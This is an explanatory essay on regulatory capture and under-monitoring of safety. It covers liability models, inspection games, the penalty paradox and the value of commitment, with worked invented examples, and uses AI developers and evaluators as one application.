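# Regulatory capture through monitoring costs: when the regulated firm funds or staffs its own oversight

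## Why firms spend too little on safety, and who checks them

Regulatory capture is oversight that serves the regulated firm at the public's expense. Social scientists have written about it since the 1950s, first in railways, trucking and broadcasting, later in banking, oil drilling and medicines, and in the past few years in artificial intelligence. Capture can happen without the bribes or favours people usually associate with it. A regulator with a fixed budget, or an auditor paid by the firm it audits, can have sensible reasons of its own for looking less closely than the public would wish.

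Offshore oil drilling in the United States is a well-known example. In the spring of 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, and oil from a BP well poured into the sea. The Minerals Management Service, which oversaw drilling safety, also managed the government's oil and gas leases and collected the money from them. It had let BP and dozens of other companies drill in the Gulf without first getting the endangered-species permits the law required, and had exempted them from filing environmental impact statements. Some of its scientists said their superiors overruled or altered reports that found a high risk of an accident. By October 2011 the government had broken up the agency, and separate offices now collect the money and enforce safety.

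Commentators called the agency captured almost at once. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, find the charge plausible, but they compare it to suspecting a son of murder because neighbours heard him quarrel with his father. The quarrel only makes him a suspect. Carpenter and Moss complain that people who study regulation constantly treat this kind of suspicion as proof.

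### The firm, the monitor and the public

Safety oversight usually involves three parties. A firm's activity can do harm, and the firm can spend money to make harm less likely. The public suffers the harm, including people who never bought anything from the firm. A monitor checks the firm's safety, and may be a public regulator, a private auditor, or an evaluator who tests products such as AI systems.

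The public funds monitors through taxes, or the firm funds them through fees, levies and contracts. A client-paid auditor is one the firm both chooses and pays. Staff move between firms and monitors, since people who understand an industry well enough to inspect it have often worked in it and may want to again. Some monitors work inside the firm, such as an embedded evaluator, an outsider who works within an AI developer and has continuing access to its systems and staff. Information mostly starts with the firm. The monitor obtains it by asking or investigating, and the public relies on the monitor to pass it on.

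Five quantities describe the monitor's position.

| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| c | monitoring cost | what one inspection costs the monitor in money, staff time and effort |
| d | detection probability | the chance that an inspection finds a violation that is there |
| u | violation rate | the probability that the firm skips the required safety measures |
| L | accident loss | what the monitor itself loses if an accident happens at a firm it oversees |
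| B | dependence cost | what the monitor loses by reporting a violation: fees, future contracts, access or job prospects |

A monitor that cares about its own position weighs the costs c and B against its expected loss from an accident, which is L times the probability of an accident. If the costs are greater, it will probably under-monitor, that is, inspect less often or less thoroughly than would be best for society.

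### Rules bought and rules left unchecked

Many readers will know capture in an older sense. In *The theory of economic regulation*, Stigler (1971) argued that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He said an industry can want four things from the state: cash, control over the entry of new rivals, curbs on substitute products, and help in fixing prices. Cash is the least attractive, because every newcomer to the industry would claim a share of it.

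Stigler's most telling evidence concerns trucks. By the early 1930s every American state limited their weight, and the railways, which were losing short-haul freight to them, helped shape the limits. Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of only 7,000 pounds on trucks that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with trains, but 14,000 pounds on trucks that served only one. Across the 48 states, limits were looser where the average rail haul was long and trucks threatened the railways less. They were also looser where farms had many trucks and where the roads were good, so the railways did not get everything they wanted. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article, though readers have associated it with him ever since.

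Stigler argued that industries seek regulation that benefits them. With safety, the usual worry is instead that the rules stay in place while the checking weakens, an idea older than Stigler's. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president against seeking repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act, under which a federal commission supervised the railroads. He wrote that the commission satisfied the popular clamour for supervision while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal". Scholars have quoted the letter for decades as proof that the commission was captured, but Carpenter and Moss object that it proves only what one interested observer expected.

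Moss and Carpenter call industry pressure for less regulation "corrosive capture". They think it is probably now considerably more common than pressure for more regulation, because so much modern regulation deals with health, safety and the environment and cuts across industries. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in early 2024. Most interviewees worried that rules would be too weak or would never arrive, though most also thought that American AI policy was not captured at that point. They talked a good deal about the content of rules and much less about enforcement, which is odd, because a strict rule that nobody checks can leave the public about as exposed as a lax one.

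Wei and colleagues define capture as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence. By that definition, a regulator that inspects too little only because inspectors are expensive is not captured, even though the firm benefits. If it inspects too little because of the firm's money or staff, it is captured. The distinction matters for remedies because a bigger budget may fix the first problem but do nothing about inspectors who hope for a job with the firm.

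### What the firm counts and what it leaves out

If firms took enough care unprompted, weak monitors would be a minor nuisance. The economic model of accidents explains why they often do not. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, lets a firm choose how much to spend on care, x. More care lowers the probability of an accident, p(x), though each extra dollar buys a smaller reduction than the one before. An accident does harm h. Society does best when the firm picks the x that minimises

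x + p(x) · h,

which is the cost of care plus the expected harm. The firm faces a different sum. Victims sue only with probability q, and a firm with assets y cannot pay out more than y, however great the harm. So it minimises

x + p(x) · q · min{h, y}.

The two expressions have the same form, so Shavell concludes that the firm takes the care that would be right if the harm were q · min{h, y} instead of h. The firm compares the cost of safety with the liability it avoids, so it counts the harm it prevents only to the extent that it would have been liable for it.

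In an invented example, a firm can spend $6 million on safety measures that lower the probability of an accident by 2 percentage points. An accident would do $1 billion of harm, so the measures prevent $20 million of expected harm (0.02 × $1 billion), for a net benefit to society of $14 million. But victims would sue only half the time, and the firm can pay at most its $400 million in assets, so the measures reduce its expected liability by only $4 million (0.02 × 0.5 × $400 million). The firm skips the measures because they cost more than they save it.

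The firm gains 2 by skipping the safety measures. The victims lose 16, because their expected harm rises by 20 and their expected compensation by only 4. The firm knows the risk exactly and need not be malicious to make this choice.

Firms spend too little on safety mainly because the harm falls on outsiders. A customer who might be hurt can pay extra for a safer product or go elsewhere. Someone who lives downwind has no such dealings with the firm, so without liability law the firm's calculation would include none of the 20. The law adds back 4. What happens to the other 16 depends on two leaks.

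One reason firms spend too little on safety is that the people they harm often don't sue. Shavell's examples of this are mostly about health and the environment. A man with lung cancer may not know whether his workplace, his medical X-rays or bad luck caused it. Harm may also appear only after many years, or be spread so thinly over many people that no single victim finds a lawsuit worthwhile. Another reason is that a firm's limited wealth caps what even a successful suit can recover.

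In the example, neither problem alone would stop the firm from buying the safety measures, which cost 6. If victims always sued, taking care would save the firm 0.02 × 400 = 8. If victims sued half the time but the firm could pay in full, it would save 10. With both problems, the firm's expected liability per accident is 200, and it needs to be at least 300 for the measures to be worth buying. It would reach 300 if courts raised the chance of suit to 75 per cent, or if the firm had assets of 600.

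The cap causes a bigger problem when accidents are very large. Suppose the harm were 10,000 instead of 1,000. The measures would then prevent 200 of expected harm, but the firm would still save only 4, because it can't lose more than its assets. Liability gives firms a reasonably good incentive to take care when the possible harm is smaller than their assets. Beyond that point, they take no more care as the possible harm grows.

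### Firms that cannot pay

A firm is judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay for the harm it may cause. *The Judgment Proof Opportunity* (van ’t Veld, Rausser and Simon, 1997) argues that firms deliberately keep few assets where the liability falls, whereas early models treated a firm's wealth as given. Its main example is the US Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which in effect removed the dollar limits on liability for oil spills. Royal Dutch/Shell and Elf Aquitaine announced that they would cut back American shipments in vessels they owned or managed. Refiners began to avoid taking title to oil until it reached their plants, and a Texas trader offered to own the oil in transit and bear the liability risk for at least 10 cents a barrel. Some shippers prepared to split their fleets into companies that each owned one ship.

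Such companies owned 29.6 per cent of the ocean-going tankers trading in the United States in 1980 and 45.5 per cent in 1991. The comparison starts ten years before the Act, so part of the rise may have had other causes. The announcements of 1990 are better evidence of motive than the percentages.

In the running example, the firm could move its dangerous activity into a subsidiary with assets of 100. The safety measures would then save the firm 1 instead of 4, but the harm to outsiders would not change.

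T. R. Beard argued in 1990 that poor firms may take the right amount of care or even too much, which is a serious objection to the claim that they take too little. If an accident would bankrupt the firm anyway, the money it spent on safety would otherwise have gone to creditors and victims, so safety costs the owners less than its price. The argument is sound, but the effect is small for rare accidents. In the example, Beard's reasoning would lead the firm to buy the measures only if the probability of an accident without them exceeded about 69 per cent.

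Van 't Veld and colleagues have a more basic reply. Owners who see the danger will pay out spare cash as dividends rather than leave it in the firm for victims to collect, so every dollar spent on care is again a dollar less for them. In the paper's model, firms with enough assets to cover any accident choose the socially best accident rate, and firms with fewer assets choose a strictly higher one. The proof covers only firms financed entirely by shareholders, and creditors might complicate it.

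In the same model, a monopolist takes too little care or charges too high a price, and the two faults never cancel out. Its greater wealth does not solve the problem, even though it might be expected to take more care because it has more to lose.

### What competition does

Competition could lead firms to discipline each other on safety, but it could also lead them to undercut each other, because a firm that spends 6 on safety while its competitors spend nothing has to charge more or earn less. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) presents a model of AI firms in which both effects occur to some extent.

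One company provides a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, and at least two competing firms build products on it. Tsoy's example is travel agencies whose chatbot might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The provider first decides how much to invest in safety. Each firm then bargains with the provider over an access fee, adds its own safety investment, and finally decides how much to sell. Accidents cost the firms money, through lost reputation or fines, but cost the provider nothing directly. The provider gains from safety only because firms will pay a higher fee for a safer model.

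Safety investment in the model means collecting training data. A firm's cost per unit of output is

a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β,

where k is the firm's own data and n is the provider's. The term b measures how much accidents cost when data are scarce, and β how quickly more data reduce that cost. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 because the provider's data fit each firm's task less well than its own. The provider's data do have one great advantage, which is that all the firms benefit from them at once.

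Each firm has a target level of safety and adds to whatever the provider has done until it reaches that target. Competition pushes the target above the level that would maximise the industry's total profit, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals, which benefits the firm but not the industry. The provider, by contrast, may invest too little, because it bears the whole cost of its investment and gets only part of the resulting surplus in fees. The firms would collectively be willing to pay it to do more, but each bargains alone.

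Even here, more competition can reduce safety. Each additional rival lowers the firms' target because lower profits give them less reason to invest, but the provider invests more when it has more customers. As the number of firms grows, total investment therefore falls at first and then rises. As the firms' products become closer substitutes, the firms' target first falls and then rises.

These results give only limited support to the claim that markets overspend on safety. Tsoy models the ordinary errors that more data can reduce and leaves out catastrophic risks. The main benchmarks are industry profit and a welfare measure that omits the direct harm accidents do to consumers. Even by that welfare measure, the firms' target is too high only when competition is strong. Under Tsoy's formula, this never happens with two firms, and with three it happens only if their products are very close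 substitutes, above roughly 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the running example, competition affects the 6 and the 4 but not the 16 that outsiders bear without compensation, because the 16 doesn't appear in any competitor's accounts.

### Why liability needs regulation beside it

A rule requiring the safety measures would deliver society's gain of 14 if the firm obeyed, whatever its assets and however rarely victims sued. Shavell argues for regulation because it controls behaviour directly in this way, but he argues against relying on it alone because the regulator knows less than the firm. In his model, the regulator knows how harm varies across firms but not how much harm any particular firm would cause. It therefore has to set one standard for all, and the best single standard suits a firm of average risk. Safer firms then spend too much and more dangerous firms too little.

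Combining regulation with liability fixes some of this. The regulator can set a lower standard than it would with regulation alone, because the more dangerous firms will exceed it for fear of being sued. In Shavell's example, each firm might do between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, and the best standard under regulation alone requires every firm to spend $86.12 on care. When liability also applies, the best standard depends on how much liability firms escape.

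| Assets | Chance of suit | Better tool if only one is available | Best standard with both | Firms for which the standard is binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | liability | $70 | those with harm below about $13,000 |
| $70,000 | 65% | liability | $76 | those with harm below about $31,000 |
| $60,000 | 50% | regulation | $86.12 | all |

Where firms have the fewest assets and are sued least often, liability adds nothing, so safety depends entirely on the standard. The most dangerous firm in that row still faces liability for 30 per cent of the harm it could cause, compared with 20 per cent for the firm in the running example.

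Shavell also considers risks that the regulator understands better than firms do. Firms that underestimate a danger take too little care even if they would have to pay for all the harm they cause, which strengthens the case for a standard. He tentatively suggests that actual law roughly follows this pattern. Liability covers cases such as a tree falling on a neighbour's garage, where the owner knows the tree and the neighbour knows whom to sue. Regulation has the larger role in nuclear plants, asbestos and medicines, where the harm can exceed any firm's assets or be hard to trace. He adds that interest groups have clearly shaped the law too.

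A standard that is too low can also reduce safety. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model an AI provider and one firm that adapts its system. They prove that a minimum standard for the adapting firm, set below the safety level the two would have reached unregulated, can leave the final product less safe than no standard would. This can happen even though the firm would have exceeded the minimum anyway, because the provider moves first and changes its own choice once it knows what the firm must do. A standard at or above the unregulated level cannot backfire in this way.

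In Tsoy's model with several competing firms, a minimum standard never lowers safety investment, whether it applies to the provider or to the firms. Tsoy attributes the disagreement with the earlier model to that model's simpler cost function and its lack of explicit competition and bargaining. Neither model has been tested against data, so the safest inference is the one both support, that a standard set above the level of safety the market already delivers does not reduce safety as long as everyone stays in business. A very strict standard lowers profits, so firms may stop using the provider's model and the provider may leave the market.

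New liability for the provider has a less predictable effect in Tsoy's framework, because it raises the reward for safety but also shrinks the profits that make investment worthwhile. Investment falls if the new liability consists largely of costs that safety work cannot reduce. If the government only shifts existing liability from the firms to the provider, investment stays the same and the access fee goes up.

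These conclusions about standards assume that firms comply. Shavell makes meeting the standard a precondition for operating, and says in a footnote that imperfect enforcement would not change his analysis in an essential way. Tsoy assumes an audit procedure with sufficiently large fines, at a fixed administrative cost to the regulator. But Shavell also observes that courts incur costs only after somebody has suffered harm, whereas a regulator must pay to check compliance whether or not an accident happens. That expense is the monitoring cost, c. Until somebody pays it, the standard is unenforced and the firm in the example still compares 6 with 4.

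## Why a regulator that bears the cost of monitoring inspects too little

Suppose the monitor is a public regulator that nobody has bribed, that the firm does not fund, and whose staff do not hope to work at the firm. Its dependence cost B is zero, but it still pays c for every inspection, and an inspection that finds nothing looks like wasted money. Economists analyse its choice with an inspection game, a model in which one side decides whether to break a rule and the other decides whether to check. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the field from work on arms control in the 1960s to auditing and environmental surveillance.

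### What each side weighs

The invented firm of the previous section gains 2 (all amounts are in millions of dollars) by skipping measures that would lower the probability of an accident by 2 percentage points. A law now requires the measures. The regulator can inspect before any accident happens, at a cost of c = 4, and an inspection finds a violation with probability d = 0.8. If it does, the firm must install the measures and pay a fine of 18. The regulator is very public-spirited and counts an accident as a loss of L = 1,000, the whole harm to society. These figures are also invented.

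An inspection does some good only if the firm has skipped the measures, which happens with probability u, and the inspector notices. The probability of an accident then falls by 0.02. The regulator therefore inspects only if

u × d × (fall in accident probability) × L ≥ c.

With the example's numbers, the left side is 16u, so inspecting is worthwhile only if the firm violates at least 25 per cent of the time.

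The firm makes its own calculation. If the regulator inspects with probability m, a violating firm expects to gain

2 − m × d × (2 + 18) = 2 − 16m,

because a firm that is found out loses the 2 it had saved as well as the 18. Violating pays as long as m is below 12.5 per cent.

Neither side can settle on a certain action. If the firm always complied, the regulator would stop spending 4 on inspections that find nothing. With no inspections, the firm would start to violate. The regulator would then inspect every time, the firm would go back to complying, and the regulator would lose interest again. The only stable outcome, in which neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone (a Nash equilibrium), has both of them acting unpredictably:

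u = c / (d × fall in accident probability × L) = 4/16 = 25%

m = gain from violating / (d × (gain + fine)) = 2/16 = 12.5%.

This can happen without anyone deciding at random. Among a hundred similar firms, it is enough that about 25 skip the measures and the regulator visits 12 or 13, without the firms knowing which of them will be visited.

The violation rate depends only on the regulator's costs and benefits. If inspections cost half as much, the rate falls by half, to 12.5 per cent. If inspectors miss more violations, so that d drops from 0.8 to 0.4, the rate doubles to 50 per cent. The firm's gain from violating and the fine it risks affect only how often the regulator inspects.

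### The paradox of penalties

If the fine rises from 18 to 38, the inspection rate that leaves the firm indifferent between complying and violating falls to 2/(0.8 × 40), or 6.25 per cent, while the violation rate stays at 25 per cent. The higher fine deters firms at first, but once fewer than a quarter of them violate, inspections no longer repay their cost, and the regulator cuts back until violating is tempting again. Because inspectors then catch and correct fewer violations, the expected harm to the public from skipped measures rises slightly, from 4.5 to 4.75.

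Tsebelis (1990), in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*, drew this conclusion about criminals and the police. More than twenty years earlier, Gary Becker's economic analysis of crime had recommended combining very high penalties with rare enforcement. Tsebelis thought this tradition committed what he called the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, which *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) explains. A speeding driver who considers only how likely the police are to catch him treats them like the weather, but the police respond to how many people speed.

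The paradox depends on who keeps the fine. The regulator does not keep it in Franckx (2002), in *Penalty and crime with lumpy choices*, or in most of these models. If the regulator in the example did keep its fines, catching a violator would be worth 20 + 18 to it, and the violation rate would be about 13 per cent. Raising the fine to 38 would lower the rate to about 9 per cent, so higher penalties would deter violations. *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?* (2016) argues that Tsebelis's result is misleading for tax evasion because the two sides' payoffs are not independent.

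Jack Hirshleifer and Eric Rasmusen had objected in 1992 that real offenders choose how far to break a rule and police choose how hard to look. When both choices are matters of degree, each side can settle on a definite level that depends on the penalty. Franckx examined the case in which firms have only a few spending levels to choose from, and found partial support for both views. Small changes in fines alter only the inspection rate, as Tsebelis said, but large ones can move the firm to a different kind of behaviour. In the running example, a fine below 0.5 would not deter even a firm that expected an inspection every time, so the firm would always violate and the regulator would always inspect. Raising such a fine to 18 reduces violations from 100 to 25 per cent, but raising it further does not reduce them any more.

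Laboratory evidence also counts against the strict paradox. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, conclude from their experiments that punishment does deter, because people do not think as many steps ahead as the theory requires. A would-be offender notices the higher fine but does not foresee that inspectors will check less often. In an experiment by Feess, Schramm and Wohlschlegel (2014), reported in *The Impact of Fine Size and Uncertainty on Punishment and Deterrence*, participants stole far less often than people who cared only about money would have. High fines weakened enforcement in a different way in that experiment, because participants judging a suspect punished less often when the fine was high and the evidence unclear. A company with a compliance department may look further ahead than a laboratory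 volunteer, so these results probably understate the paradox for large firms.

Ishikawa and Fontanari dropped the assumption that people calculate carefully. In their simulations, citizens and inspectors copy whoever is doing better, in populations small enough for chance to matter. Levels of crime and inspection circle around the equilibrium until one behaviour dies out by chance. Crime is more likely to be the one that disappears when penalties are high or barely larger than the gain from crime than when they are in between. This result weakens where inspectors are very scarce compared with the people they watch, as is usual in regulation. The size of the penalty then stops mattering again, and the outcome depends on how common crime was at the start.

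### A regulator that feels a tenth of the harm

Officials often mind an accident much less than society does, because the victims are strangers and the accident may come after they have left office. Suppose the regulator's loss from an accident, L, is 100, while society's is still 1,000. Even if the firm is certain to be violating, an inspection is now worth only 0.8 × 0.02 × 100 = 1.6 to the regulator, and it costs 4. So the regulator never inspects, the firm always violates, and the expected harm to the public is 20.

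Franckx proves more generally that when an inspection costs more than the agency could gain by catching the worst offender, the agency never inspects and the firm spends nothing on compliance. In the example, this happens at any L below 250. Raising the fine, even tenfold, would change nothing because the agency can't impose it without inspecting. Because no industry money or influence is involved, this is under-monitoring without capture in the sense that Wei and colleagues use.

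### What a binding promise would achieve

If the regulator binds itself to inspect 13 per cent of the time, whatever it expects to find, the firm's expected gain from violating becomes 2 − 16 × 0.13 = −0.08, so the firm complies. The ability to bind oneself in advance is called commitment. The table compares the cases, counting only the harm from skipped measures.

| Regulator | Fine | Inspection rate | Violation rate | Expected harm to the public | Expected inspection cost |
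|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L = 1,000, cannot commit | 18 | 12.5% | 25% | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| L = 1,000, cannot commit | 38 | 6.25% | 25% | 4.75 | 0.25 |
| L = 100, cannot commit | 18 | 0% | 100% | 20 | 0 |
| Can commit | 18 | just over 12.5% | 0% | 0 | about 0.5 |
| Can commit | 38 | just over 6.25% | 0% | 0 | about 0.25 |

With a fine of 18, the public-spirited regulator inspects almost equally often whether or not it can commit. Commitment changes the firm's belief about what would happen if it behaved well. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014), which builds on work by Michael Maschler, gives a general proof that an inspector who can commit chooses the same inspection probability as before, or very slightly more, and that the firm then obeys the law with certainty. The firm is no worse off, and the inspector gets the whole improvement. In the example, the regulator's combined loss from accidents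 and inspection costs drops from 5 to about 0.5. Raising the fine also becomes useful again, because a committed regulator that can impose a fine of 38 needs only half as many inspections as one limited to 18.

Even the regulator with L = 100 does better if it can commit to inspecting. It then pays about 0.5 for inspections and has no violations, whereas without commitment it expects to lose 0.02 × 100 = 2 from the extra accident risk. A single inspection costs this regulator more than catching a violator could be worth to it, but a policy of inspecting is still worthwhile because it also deters violations when no inspector visits. The regulator would prefer to do nothing only if L were below 25. Monitoring cost therefore explains the failure in the third row only if the regulator is also unable to commit to a policy that would be in its own interest.

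Such promises are hard to keep once they succeed. When every firm complies, each inspection costs 4 and finds nothing, so a manager looking for savings will cancel some, and outsiders will have trouble noticing. In *Recursive Inspection Games*, the inspector uses a roulette wheel whose odds others can verify, but few agencies let the public watch them draw lots. A legislature that judges the agency by how many violators it catches has a harder problem, because the committed regulator in the example catches nobody, and neither does one that never inspects. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* analyses an authority that sees only how many offenders its monitor detects. When several levels of effort would produce the same number, the authority can get only the lowest of them from the monitor. Stiffer punishment can reduce deterrence by lowering the most effort the authority can get.

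Garvie and Keeler (1994), in *Incomplete enforcement with endogenous regulatory choice*, assume that governments can commit well enough, because agencies can tax, legislate and coerce in ways private firms cannot. The law sometimes fixes how often inspections happen. American rules require supervisors to examine most banks every year, and simple, well-rated banks with assets under $10 billion every two years. Such a schedule removes the temptation to skip visits, but an examiner can keep to it and still look less closely, which lowers d.

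Cheaper observation is another remedy. *Environmental enforcement with endogenous ambient monitoring* (Franckx 2002) models an agency that can measure pollution in the surrounding air or water before deciding whether to inspect anyone. If the measurements are cheap enough and fines can be as high as possible, the agency's best policy is to choose at random between measuring and doing nothing.

### Why firms comply more than their fines would suggest

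The model's predictions look too pessimistic compared with some of the American evidence on pollution. Heyes (2000), in *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, surveys the Harrington paradox, named after the economist Winston Harrington. Environmental agencies usually let violators go, and expected penalties were small compared with the cost of compliance, yet firms seemed to comply most of the time. In Connecticut, inspectors recorded about 800 violations in an average year and imposed penalties in 21 cases, averaging $221.

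Harrington's explanation assumes that the agency deals with the same firms repeatedly and can sort them into two groups by the result of their last inspection. If a firm in the good group commits a violation, the agency moves it to the bad group without a fine. The next violation there brings the maximum fine. A firm in the bad group has two reasons to comply, since it avoids the fine and can return to the good group. The agency can therefore get firms to comply part of the time, even if the maximum fine alone is too low to make them comply at all, and it rarely collects fines.

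Anthony Heyes and Neil Rickman offered a different explanation, in which the agency overlooks some violations in exchange for compliance elsewhere. Suppose a firm has two plants, compliance costs 15 at each, and the maximum fine is 10 per plant. If the agency punished every violation, the firm would pay 20 in fines rather than spend 30 on compliance. If the agency instead offers to overlook one plant when the firm cleans up the other, the firm spends 15 and complies at one plant. But if compliance cost only 8 at each plant, the firm would comply at both without the offer and at only one with it. An agency that does not know a firm's compliance costs therefore cannot be sure whether the offer will raise or lower compliance.

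These explanations make capture harder to prove. An agency using either strategy would leave a record similar to Connecticut's 800 violations and 21 fines, which might otherwise suggest that the agency served the polluters. Private lawsuits against the firms it spares could even undermine the agency's strategy by punishing violations it had agreed to overlook.

Repetition does not reliably solve the commitment problem, however. Models of reputation often assume commitment from the outset. In *Regulation by reputation* (2006), for example, the regulator commits to inspecting past violators more intensively. *Inspection games with long-run inspectors* (Andreozzi, 2008) shows that a forward-looking police officer may tolerate more violations than a short-sighted one when potential offenders are short-sighted. But repetition can help. *Ambient environmental inspections in repeated enforcement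 games* describes an agency that permanently monitors pollution at each firm's property line. It obtains partial compliance without penalising anyone, even in settings where a single encounter would produce no compliance. The agency still has to commit to monitoring, but permanent monitoring is easier to verify than random visits.

Firms may also comply for reasons other than the fine. Heyes cites a study by S. G. Badrinath and Paul Bolster of American enforcement cases between 1972 and 1991, which found that a firm's stock-market value fell by 0.43 per cent in the week it settled. For all but the smallest firms, that loss was far larger than the penalty. Some managers are also honest and report violations even when lying would be profitable.

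Bad measurement may explain part of the puzzle. Agencies usually list a plant as compliant unless they have shown otherwise, so an agency that seldom inspects will record high compliance. The US General Accounting Office estimated in 1979 that only 3 per cent of the sources listed as fully compliant with air pollution limits were. A White House study found that 65 per cent of industrial sources violated air limits, but only 11 per cent of the time, and that their excess emissions came to 10 per cent of the standards. Whether firms comply "most of the time" depends heavily on which of these figures one uses.

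Evidence on how firms respond to enforcement fits the inspection game better. Wayne Gray and Mary Deily found the feedback that drives the model: American steel plants complied more when regulators enforced more, and regulators enforced less where plants complied. Firms' response can be small, however. Louis Nadeau estimated that 10 per cent more monitoring by the Environmental Protection Agency shortened violations by 0.6 to 4.2 per cent.

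### Self-reporting and concealment

Regulators save on inspections by requiring firms to report on themselves. According to a 1990 study that Heyes cites, American state agencies on average required this of 28 per cent of air pollution sources and 84 per cent of water pollution sources. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argued that self-reporting saves enforcement money because an agency need not track down violators who report themselves. In Arun Malik's model, the agency audits firms less often but punishes them more often under self-reporting.

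Somebody still has to verify the reports, which brings back the original problem, because a regulator that believed every report would have no reason to check any. Firms also hide violations if the fine for a violation is too high compared with the fine for hiding one. In a model by John Livernois and Chris McKenna, where pollution controls sometimes fail, higher fines can therefore reduce compliance, because firms leave broken equipment unrepaired rather than report it.

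Firms can also lower the probability of detection. Heyes describes companies that set up clean, redundant areas of a plant for inspectors to sample, or buy surrounding land so that inspectors with remote sensors must stand further away. In his analysis, more frequent inspections encourage such concealment, while more thorough ones encourage firms to use equipment that is easier to inspect. He concludes that agencies should inspect more thoroughly and less often than the standard models recommend.

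### Many firms and one budget

Real agencies must also divide a fixed budget among many firms. Suppose a regulator that can commit oversees 100 copies of the example's firm and has 50 to spend on inspections. That pays for visits to 12.5 per cent of them, just enough to deter them all. If the number of firms doubles but the budget stays the same, spreading inspections evenly gives each firm a 6.25 per cent chance of a visit, and all 200 violate. The regulator does better to announce that it will divide its inspections among 100 of the firms and ignore the rest. That deters the first 100, but even with commitment the budget is too small to deter the others.

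In Garvie and Keeler's model, firms choose how far to exceed a pollution limit, so compliance erodes gradually instead of collapsing. The agency also has to pay for lawyers and paperwork before a court will fine anyone. If n is the number of identical firms and s measures how strongly extra spending on a case raises the penalty for a further breach, the agency does best to inspect the share

(1 − s) × budget / (n × c)

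of firms, and to spend the fraction s of its budget on pursuing violators. More firms or costlier inspections mean that it monitors a smaller share of them and that pollution above the limit rises.

The same formula explains why some agencies appear lenient. An agency with little support from courts and politicians has a low s, so it visits firms often and seldom pursues sanctions. When monitoring is expensive and society regards the offence as a crime, as with the secret dumping of hazardous waste, the agency inspects rarely and prosecutes vigorously. A larger budget pays for more inspections under either approach but doesn't change the approach much. An agency that keeps negotiating with polluters may therefore be responding to a lack of support from the courts rather than to the polluters' wishes.

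Bank supervision provides unusually direct evidence of what happens when inspectors are scarce. In *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision*, Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend (2021) used records of the hours that Federal Reserve staff spent supervising American bank holding companies. Supervisors spend more time on banks already in trouble, which can make supervision look harmful, so the economists used differences in hours that had little to do with a bank's own condition, such as when a bank received less attention because others in the same Federal Reserve district needed more. They estimate that doubling the hours spent on a bank lowers its probability of severe stress the next year by 2.3 percentage points, from an average of 5.3 per cent. For the riskiest banks, the estimated reduction is 8 percentage points.

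After the 2007–09 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve increased its supervisory staff by roughly half and shifted their time towards large banks. Eisenbach and colleagues calculate that if the Fed had had its 2014 staffing in 2007, bank distress would have been about 10 per cent lower during the crisis and just after it. The shift towards large banks made those banks safer but raised risk at small ones by more, so average risk across all banks rose. The shift may still have been sensible, since the failure of a large bank can bring down others. Supervisors also spent less time on risky banks than the model's estimate of supervision's effect would justify, which weakened their response to risk by about 30 per cent.

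The staffing estimate depends on the model's assumptions about how supervisors divide their time. Two of the three economists worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which employs such supervisors. "Severe stress" includes a failing grade from the supervisors, but the results are similar for outright failures and for low profits. Eisenbach and colleagues roughly estimate that the benefit of hiring more supervisors exceeds the cost.

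## What changes when the firm supplies the money or the staff

In the previous section, the regulator's only cost was monitoring, so it had no reason to hide a violation it found. A monitor that depends on the firm also incurs a dependence cost, B, if it reports a violation. For example, it may lose next year's contract.

### Looking and reporting

The monitor now has two decisions to make. Suppose an inspector has already found that the firm skipped the safety measures. A report forces the firm to install them, which lowers the monitor's expected accident loss but costs it B. So the monitor reports if

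(fall in accident probability) × L > B.

In the running example (invented figures, in millions of dollars), the left side is 0.02 × 1,000 = 20, so the public-spirited regulator reports as long as B is below 20.

It must first decide whether to look, and a monitor that thinks ahead knows that any violation it finds and reports will cost it B. Looking is worthwhile only if

u × d × [(fall in accident probability) × L − B] ≥ c,

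which in the example is u × 0.8 × (20 − B) ≥ 4. As before, violations settle at the rate that just makes inspections worth their cost, and that rate is now 4 / (0.8 × (20 − B)). It reaches 100 per cent when B is 15. Above 15, the monitor stays at home even if it is sure that the firm is violating.

| B | Would report a violation it found | Inspection rate | Violation rate | Violators caught per 100 firms | Expected harm to the public, per firm |
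|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | 12.5% | 25% | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | yes | 12.5% | 50% | 5 | 9 |
| 17 | yes | 0% | 100% | 0 | 20 |
| 25 | no | 0% | 100% | 0 | 20 |

The monitor with B = 17 is honest. If it found a violation, it would report it and gain 3. But an inspection costs 4 and is worth at most 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, so it never inspects. Nobody has taken a bribe or suppressed a report, and an investigator who read all the monitor's files would find only that it made no visits, which a tight budget could plausibly explain. Under Wei and colleagues' definition, this is still capture, because the monitor would have inspected if it had not depended on the firm.

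The monitor with B = 25 would cover up a violation if it found one, but it never looks, so outsiders cannot tell it from the monitor with B = 17. A heavy penalty for cover-ups would make the B = 25 monitor report anything it found, but would give it no reason to start looking. Evidence that arrives without a search, such as a tip from an employee, is more useful here. The monitor with B = 17 would act on a tip, though it would never have searched for the same facts itself.

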